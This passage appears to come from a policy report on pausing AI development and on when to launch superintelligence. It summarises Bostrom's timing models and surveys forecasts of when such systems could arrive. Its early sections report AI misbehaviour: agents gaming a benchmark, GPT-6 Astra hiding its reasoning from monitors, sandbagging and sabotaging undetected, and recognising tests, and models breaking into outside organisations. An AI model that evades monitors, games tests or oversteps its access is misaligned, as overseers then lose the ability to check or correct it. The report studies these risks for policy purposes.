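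Another experiment more closely resembled the problem of aligning a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet had chosen the data by how much it improved scores on that same audit, and the difference in ability between the two models was small.

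Correcting known failures may reveal little about progress on future ones. Researchers could write tests for these failures because they had already seen them, but a superintelligence might fail in ways that weaker systems never did. It might also learn to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that some failures may appear only after days of independent work. Each idea would then take longer to test, so agents could try far fewer of them, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

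Some of the agents also cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, most of them resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None became a winning method, but the agents had not been trying hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could mislead people even if the agents are honest. Much of this research requires judgements that people find hard to check, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a system is safe. If people and AIs overlook the same errors, developers could become confident in a system that is not aligned. Stronger models may therefore speed up the research people can check, while the rest still depends on slow human judgement.

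### Safety is becoming harder to measure

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with evidence that it behaved better but was harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. A measure of that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, Forkast reports. OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, according to The Stack.

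When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed. These results show that Astra can hide its behavior when asked to, but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages in ordinary text.

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere, though it may still do so. Discarding the tests it recognised would help only if testers could identify them, which is harder when the model writes down less of its reasoning.

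Part of the concern is how future models will be designed. Astra's looped architecture runs information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. An early pause could give companies time to agree on one before they depend on models that would violate it.

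Anthropic has had a similar problem with its own tests. After its models broke into outside organisations, it acknowledged that its audits before release had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive models, and it has since added tests for the behaviour behind the incidents. Anthropic can evidently reduce a failure once it knows about it, but the lack of warning is more important for superintelligence, because there might be no chance to correct the first serious failure.

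### What else time could buy

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants a slowdown partly so that the world is ready when superintelligence arrives. Agreeing on treaties and laws can take years, whatever tools people have, so someone who expects little from early technical research could still want an early pause.

People do not always use extra time well. More than three years after the 2023 pause letter, the White House had obtained only an unenforceable accord. Public concern has grown faster than federal law, and two thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. This concern does not show that they understand the choices better. A pause would let people gain experience with existing models before more capable ones replaced them, but people would also need reliable information about what the existing models had done.

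Extra time could improve protection against misuse even if alignment research made no progress. OpenAI says Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the most capable models stopped improving for a year, software owners with access to them could find and repair flaws before comparable models became widely available.

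### What delay can cost

A pause by one careful developer gives less careful ones time to catch up, and rivals can move quickly. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that stopped for several months could find newer models on the market when it resumed.

Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Suppose a year of research would reduce the leader's risk from 75% to 40%, while the rival would go ahead at 75% risk. A second year might make the leader's system safer still, but by then the rival could have built the dangerous one. A two-year pause could therefore be worse than a one-year pause unless the rival also stopped.

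A leader that uses up its whole lead on an early pause cannot slow down again when a test reveals a new danger, which is the best reason to save some of it. A longer international pause avoids this problem only while it lasts. If a new government abandoned the pause, developers might resume in a hurry, perhaps with a stockpile of unused chips, before researchers had finished their work.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

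Researchers could measure how much safer a year of work makes a model. They would spend the year trying to make one model safer without making it more capable, and separate testers would look for serious failures every few months. The testers would need to invent new tests each time, so that the researchers could not just fix the failures they already knew about.

An experiment could measure how much stronger models help by having two equally good teams work for the same period, one with an older model and one with a newer model. Testers would then apply both teams' methods to a third, more capable system. Repeating the experiment with teams of different sizes would show how much progress depends on the number of people.

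Researchers could also apply each year's methods unchanged to the next few generations of models and record how much of the benefit remains. If most of it remains, that favours an early pause. If most of it disappears, developers should save more of the delay for later, provided they can still control the models.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which failures will appear in the next generation of models. A track record of correctly predicting the serious failures would weaken the claim that current methods cannot work, while repeated surprises would strengthen it. Yudkowsky and Soares could still object that the first system able to overpower humanity would differ from every system the forecasts had covered.

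All of these measurements require testers who can detect failures. Developers could test that ability by training hidden flaws into some models and asking independent auditors to find them. If auditors found 80% of the flaws in one generation of models and 40% in the next, a fall in reported failures could happen just because the auditors were missing more of them.

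## Weighing people alive now against future generations

Better evidence about safety research would not settle how long people should wait for superintelligence. If researchers could cut the risk from superintelligence by a tenth each year, it would fall from 19% to 1% in 28 years, but more than 1.7 billion people would die in that time at today's rate.

Whether delaying the transition beyond human intelligence would be worth it depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, we should consider only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is then terrible because it would kill about eight billion people. On the impersonal view, we should also consider the welfare of people whose existence depends on our choices, so extinction is also bad because it would prevent all later lives.

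Each view has consequences that many people reject. The person-affecting view fits the common belief that a couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong the child they could have had. But if everyone alive happily agreed to have no children, this view would give them no reason to regret the end of humanity. The impersonal view does give a reason. Its simplest form, however, adds up everyone's welfare, so an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

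### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who had long stressed the importance of future generations, makes the most detailed argument from the person-affecting view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when people should launch superintelligence if only those alive now count. He leaves out possibilities that most educated people would find strange, such as digital minds with moral status and trade between superintelligences.

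Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her at once, but without it she will die fairly soon anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model offers two options, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. A launch with a risk *x* of failure therefore raises life expectancy if

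(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were twice as good as life today.

The 97% limit is so high because success would give people 35 times what they would give up. It also depends on assuming that failure means death and nothing worse. If half of all failures instead left people alive for 1,400 years in misery as bad as the successful outcome is good, the limit would fall to 65% (own arithmetic).

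Bostrom adds in a note that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. On that reading, the same calculation favours a technology that is certain to kill 97% of people and give everyone else 1,400 years of life, because the average is then 42 years. Few people would approve of it. A defender could reply that choosing the survivors by lottery would make it fair, since everyone would have the same chance as in the original case. But the two cases are very different for anyone who cares about the future, because the 240 million survivors could rebuild, whereas a 97% risk of extinction would probably leave nobody.

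### When to stop waiting

Most of the paper concerns a third option, which is to wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and let *m*₁ be the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. The current risk that a launch would kill everyone is *p*, and safety research reduces it at a rate *k*. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile if

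1 + *k* × *p*/*m*₁ > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁

The left side is what each year of waiting gains per person: a year of present life, plus a better chance of the long life that follows a success. The right side is what it costs, since people who die before the launch lose their chance of that long life. Multiplying by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

People should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch when it gets there. Bostrom reaches the same rule in his Appendix A by maximising expected life-years. With an initial risk of *p*₀, his best launch date is

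*t* = (1/*k*) × ln(*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

which is exactly how long the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to the threshold.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. The continuous rate *k* is then −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

For a group of 1,000 people, launching now at a risk of 50% gives an expected total of 700,000 years of life. If they wait a year, 25 of them die, but the risk falls to 45% and the expected total rises to about 752,000. At a risk of 10%, launching now gives an expected 1,260,000 years. Waiting a year would cut the risk to 9%, but the total would fall to about 1,243,000 because the smaller reduction in risk would not make up for the 25 deaths.

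The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best wait for many combinations of risk and progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
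| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31.4 years comes from the formula, because the published table repeats 14.3 years in that cell, probably by mistake.

The wait is short if research is fast, because people soon reach the threshold. It is also short if research is very slow, because waiting gains people little and they do better to take the risk while they are still alive. In the model, if the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to go ahead immediately, despite a 50% chance that everyone dies.

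Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year makes waiting look worse than it is. That rate produces the right life expectancy, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of humanity a year, because most people are young enough to be fairly safe for decades. Setting *m*₀ to 0.8% lowers the threshold in the main example from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the wait from nine years to about 20 (own arithmetic). The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so the best date is somewhere between these two estimates.

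### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

People may care less about distant years of life. If they discount the future by 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch is then less than twice as good as never launching, so people should be much more careful about launching.

They may also expect life to be better afterwards, which is a reason to hurry. And most people are averse to risk. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function,

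*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

where *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life and γ measures risk aversion. He sets γ at 0.26, based on studies in health economics. Twice as much life is then only about 1.67 times as valuable.

The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The waits come from the paper, and we calculated the limits in the second column.

| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait if a 50% risk falls 1% a year | Best wait if it falls 10% a year |
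|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | None | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion | 61% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom says such adjustments do not overturn his basic result. That is fair when safety research is reasonably fast, since the best wait stays between about seven and 11 years. When research is slow, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years and back again. It then depends mostly on how much people value distant years, which there is no agreed way to measure.

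In Bostrom's formula, a better life after launch raises the acceptable risk only up to a limit. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, launching at a risk above 34% is never optimal, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. When the benefit is that large, people should mainly try to maximise their chance of reaching it, and a short wait for a safer launch does that.

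### Fast to AGI, then a pause

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom expects research to go at a moderate pace until AGI exists and then to speed up, because researchers can finally study the real system and use its help. He divides the time after that into four stages:

- very rapid progress, for weeks or months
- fast progress, for about a year
- slower progress, for several years
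- very slow progress after that, once researchers have solved the easier problems

Under the threshold rule, the best pause tends to end when progress slows. Suppose AGI arrives with a 20% risk, and research cuts that risk at a rate of 70% a year for three months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. Waiting is worthwhile in the first period if the risk is above 2%, and in the second if it is above 8%. After 15 months the risk has fallen to 11%. Progress then slows to 5% a year, and at that rate waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 32%, so people should launch (own arithmetic).

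In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, many scenarios would favour an earlier date, partly to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on that rapid progress, which he assumes rather than measures.

He also models what people could learn from tests when nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment.

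By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. If the system passes, people should lower their estimate to 24%, and if it fails, they should raise it to 64% (own arithmetic). Under the best policy, the launch date therefore depends on the test results, and people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In most scenarios they launch within a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

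Bostrom points out that testing helps only if decision-makers act on the results. He also assumes that a dangerous system fails tests more often than a safe one. A system that recognises tests, as GPT-6 Astra often can, might keep passing them while remaining dangerous, and people following a policy based on those tests would then launch it early.

Bostrom thinks a badly designed pause could be worse than none. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its own lead, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium might exempt military projects, and an international ban could become permanent. People might also keep putting off the launch of superintelligence. Even if nobody procrastinated, each new generation of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting and so postpone the launch again.

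Pausing only at the end is also risky. Jack Clark writes in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, because people would have to time it exactly right. Bostrom's plan therefore needs the brakes on AI development that Carlsmith wants to build, and an agreed sign that AGI has arrived.

### Who gains from haste

An average of 40 remaining years hides large differences between people. The table applies the threshold rule to people with different life expectancies, again with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year (own arithmetic):

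| Remaining years without superintelligence | Highest risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | None |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

If society delayed the launch for as long as would be best for people with 60 years left to live, about 92% of those with five years left would die before it. If the launch came when those with five years left wanted it, everyone else would face a 50% chance of immediate death.

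Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch. So should people who are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it.

He adds that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, should favour an earlier launch than people who weigh everyone's interests equally. This holds if the worst-off are the people with the fewest years left, because the old then get extra weight. If the worst-off are instead the people who have lived the fewest years, the young get extra weight and a longer wait is better.

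Bostrom rejects judging the strength of people's claims to more life only by how many years they have already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to the drug, since both would otherwise live equally long. The example is persuasive, but it leaves open whether years beyond a normal lifespan matter as much as the years before it.

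Bostrom uses the name "full cup" for the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. If this view were right, the young would have much more to lose from a failed launch of superintelligence than the old, and the best wait would be significantly longer. Bostrom thinks the view seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence would relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have. But people who would not give up more than a month for better health might also refuse to risk all their remaining time on a launch.

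### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued from the impersonal view that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years in settling other star systems. He reasoned that if people could settle them, the energy of the stars could support enormous numbers of happy lives. Every year of delay wastes some of that energy, but the stars will last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a tiny share of it, while extinction would waste all of it.

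Waiting still has a cost on this view, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, weighs that background hazard against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Suppose civilisation has a yearly risk *h* of ending before the launch, and a successful launch removes that danger. The chance that it survives until time *t* and then launches safely is

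*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*)

Waiting raises this chance as long as *k* × *p* is greater than *h* × (1 − *p*), which means as long as

*p* > *h*/(*h* + *k*)

This has the same form as the person-affecting rule, except that the hazard to civilisation replaces the individual death rate, and there is no *m*₁ term because a successful launch ends the danger. An individual's annual risk of death is far higher than the annual risk to civilisation, so the impersonal threshold is much lower.

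If *h* is 0.1% a year, the threshold for a risk that falls by 10% a year is 0.9%, and a 50% risk takes about 38 years to reach it. The table compares the two views for an initial risk of 50%. Bostrom's paper gives the waits in the middle column, and those in the right column are this report's own calculations.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for the life expectancy of people alive now | Best wait for the survival of civilisation |
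|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

The two views differ most when safety research is slow. If safety progress is 1% a year, the impersonal rule implies delaying the launch until everyone alive today is dead, while the person-affecting rule implies launching despite a 50% chance that there will be no future generations.

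Nobody knows the background hazard with much confidence. The 38-year wait is based on a hazard of 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century. If the hazard were ten times higher, the wait would shrink to 17 years, and if it were ten times lower, the wait would grow to about 60. Bostrom expects the hazard to rise as other dangerous technologies appear, which is a reason to hurry. The 38-year wait also depends on research cutting the risk by a tenth every year for decades, but progress would probably slow as the easier problems were solved.

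The impersonal view can support speed in other ways. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which Bostrom also surveys, suggests that humanity can now build doomsday weapons but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period. Someone who would welcome machines as heirs might also see less reason to delay, because they would count fewer AI takeovers as a loss of the future.

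A leader who cared only about the life expectancy of people alive now would launch at a risk of 19%, but protecting the survival of civilisation would require waiting until the risk was below 1%. Partial progress on safety could therefore be dangerous, because if researchers cut the risk from 30% to 15%, such a leader might launch instead of waiting.

Many people hold a view between these two. Suppose people alive now were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for future generations. In the main example, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of nine, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6% (own arithmetic). A modest concern for the future can therefore justify waiting for a much safer launch. However, the sacrifice would fall mostly on people who died during the extra ten years.

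Taking the impersonal view literally can also lead to alarming conclusions. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom recalls that Bostrom once valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. A government that accepted this could excuse almost any cruelty as a way to make extinction slightly less likely. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he did not want politicians to use such a claim to guide policy, and he has the same worry about the 2026 paper, which points in the opposite direction.

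### Growth and extinction

People might weigh benefits other than longer lives against the risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

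A simple version shows why (own arithmetic). Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth. Running it for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, at which point a 1% risk of extinction cancels out a 10% rise in consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today.

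If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would end up about 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years. They would then be 57% richer, and the total risk of extinction would be about 4%.

Both societies have the same technology and face the same danger, and differ only in how much they value additional wealth once they are rich. Jones also finds that people should accept a much higher total risk if the AI reduces mortality. Additional wealth matters less and less to someone who is already rich, but lower mortality gives people more years of life, which is also what extinction would take away. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic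 growth.

### What people alive now want

Bostrom does not claim to have found the best date overall. In the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that other important factors would have to be considered, and that he had planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside because of length. He also says that the models do not imply any particular policy.

Haggstrom thinks these caveats let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation while still promoting it. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the case for haste first, when the other half might never appear. A philosopher can reasonably work out the consequences of one view at a time, and the abstract states which view Bostrom takes. But the comparison with surgery appears in several places without that condition, and a politician could easily remember the comparison and forget the rest.

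Haggstrom's more important objection is that the models count people's well-being and mostly ignore their other preferences. He cares about future generations, and he expects most people would be appalled by an offer of a 1,000-year life in return for even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill or had time to think about it. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions people's consent.

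Bostrom thinks the preferences that come from people's concern for one another roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, but they might accept an earlier one for her sake.

That reply works only for relatives who are already alive. A woman who hopes to have grandchildren cannot expect them to want an earlier launch for her benefit, because a failed launch would prevent them from existing. Many people also want their language, their country or humanity itself to continue. If the person-affecting view counts what living people want as well as how long they live, these wishes are a reason to wait longer, though it is hard to say how much longer. Governments spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future, which suggests limited concern, but people can neglect the distant future and still care a great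 deal whether humanity has one.

### Life extension without superintelligence

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, people could wait much longer for a safe launch. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the threshold in the main example would fall from 19% to 10%, and the best wait would grow from nine years to 15 (own arithmetic).

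Bostrom accepts this point and gives a more dramatic example. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence, because their risk of dying during that wait would be about the same as their current risk over less than ten years.

He also models a death rate that falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI exists. With a 3% discount rate, the best pauses become only somewhat longer, partly because people are still impatient for a better life. At 1.5%, the best pauses can become very long if the initial danger is high.

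He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In his main tables he in effect gives it no chance, although he says it could change the best date considerably. He expects progress to be slow because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach most of the world. That is plausible for the next few years, but less so over several decades, especially if AI systems well short of superintelligence can help with the research. A government that wanted to reduce the harm to people from a long delay could therefore spend much more on ageing research, which would also be useful if superintelligence never came.

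### Deaths that haste may not prevent

An earlier launch saves the 170,000 people who would die during each day of delay only if it succeeds and the cures reach them. At a 50% risk of failure, the launch is as likely to kill them as to save them.

In the models, mortality falls on the day of the launch, but even a successful superintelligence might need years to test and deliver its treatments. If the cures took ten years to arrive, the best wait before launch in the main example would hardly change. Delaying the launch by a year would still delay the cures by a year, so it would lead to about as many extra deaths as it would if the cures arrived immediately.

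The size of the benefit matters more. If success gave people 100 years instead of 1,400, the best wait would be about 14 years, and if it gave them 60, nearly 20. Far fewer than 1,400 years could therefore still justify haste, but superintelligence would have to do much more than cure a few diseases.

It also depends on most people receiving the treatment. Suppose only a tenth of them did, and everyone else still had 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, so launching immediately would give a higher average than never launching at any risk below 77% (both figures are this report's own calculations). But even a 1% risk would shorten the life expectancy of the nine tenths who went untreated. The poor might well be among them, although Bostrom counts the poor among those with the most to gain from an early launch.

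## Choosing a policy when the date is unknown

Any calculation of how long to wait for superintelligence depends on when someone could build it, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. A government choosing a policy in 2027 might be months from the transition or half a century from it.

### What the forecasts date

Four groups produce many of the forecasts that people quote, and each group predicts the date of a different event. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest views of the AI Futures Project. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Volunteers make forecasts on the website Metaculus, and AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences.

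| Forecaster | Asked in | Event | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on exam questions and programming problems | October 2032 |
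| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI on the market outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
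| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Lifland and colleagues call the first event in the table the Superhuman AI Researcher. In dating it, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026) notes that members of the group moved their forecast dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030 until METR reported on Anthropic in November. It is now 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

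METR measured the twofold acceleration at Anthropic against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to three times and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts had put the chance of that much AI-driven acceleration by November below 4%. Such a large surprise is a reason to expect earlier dates, but also to trust the model less, including its new dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

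The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before that report came out. People often quote its date of 2050 without mentioning that it assumes the event happens before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that and, if so, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives a rough chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 (own arithmetic). The panel has also come to expect more of AI. On a ten-level scale of a technology's importance, where electricity is at level eight, the average forecast for AI in 2040 rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

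Anyone could check whether a system passes Metaculus's test for AGI, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the test is both too hard and too easy. A system that already does valuable research could fail on robotics, while another could pass without being able to carry out long projects or do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In a different survey in 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of the same event by 2048.

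AI Impacts has the longest survey record. Its median date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The latest results appeared in September 2026, but the 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024. Only about 10% of the people invited took part, and AI Impacts thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at frontier companies. The respondents also put the automation of every occupation 56 years after the automation of every task. The gap makes little sense because occupations consist of tasks, and AI Impacts is not sure why it is so large.

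In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI exists, while 52.4% said that reaching it would require a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample is small, but it shows how little researchers agree even on whether AGI is already here.

### Why the forecasters cannot settle it

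*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A roulette player faces ordinary risk because she knows the odds. Forecasters of the transition, by contrast, disagree about what to extrapolate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the best-known forecasts rely on benchmarks with clear right answers, which make AI look more capable than it is at messy real work. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam and METR could both be right, since METR measured progress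 mainly on tasks that are easy to check.

The forecasters' recent records favour earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to make the superforecasters' dates earlier, but 18 months of benchmark results are weaker evidence of how long it will take to overcome the last obstacles to automating every job.

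Forecasts of the harm are even harder to check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock improved forecasting by making people name a measurable event and a deadline, then waiting to see who was right. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Tetlock now works on a project that also asks AI forecasters about smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, because their record on those might reveal something about the larger risks.

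Averaging often improves forecasts when many people answer the same question and make independent mistakes, but the groups that disagree here answer different questions and share much of their evidence. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so its dates cannot simply be averaged with forecasts that allow for one. The method also matters. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* shows that the same 2023 survey can give a median date of 2047, 2073 or 2110, depending on which questions analysts use and how they combine the answers.

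An average can also be a date that nobody expects. If half the experts say 2027 and the other half 2050, the average is between 2038 and 2039. A policy designed for that date would be more than a decade late if the first group were right and more than a decade early if the second were. A better method is to average the probabilities that forecasters give to one precisely defined event happening by one deadline. The result is usable, but someone still has to decide how much weight each forecaster deserves.

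### An invented example

Suppose the transition comes either early (within a few years) or late (after several decades). A government can do nothing (acceptance), prepare by building institutions and agreeing on triggers for later restrictions (a form of governance), or restrict development now (delay). The losses below are invented and include accidents, missed benefits and the cost of the policy.

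| Policy | Loss if early | Loss if late | Regret if early | Regret if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 100 | 5 | 80 | 0 |
| Preparing with triggers | 40 | 8 | 20 | 3 |
| Restricting now | 20 | 45 | 0 | 40 |

A policy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any of the three policies would have produced in the same case. If the transition comes early, for example, preparing produces a loss 20 greater than restricting would have.

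### Expected value

The most familiar rule is to multiply each loss by its probability and choose the policy with the lowest total. Leonard Savage gave the classic defence of this rule in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), showing that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected value. On this view, a government's policies imply an estimate of the date even if it refuses to give one.

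If *q* is the chance of an early transition, the expected losses are

- doing nothing: 5 + 95*q*
- preparing: 8 + 32*q*
- restricting: 45 − 25*q*

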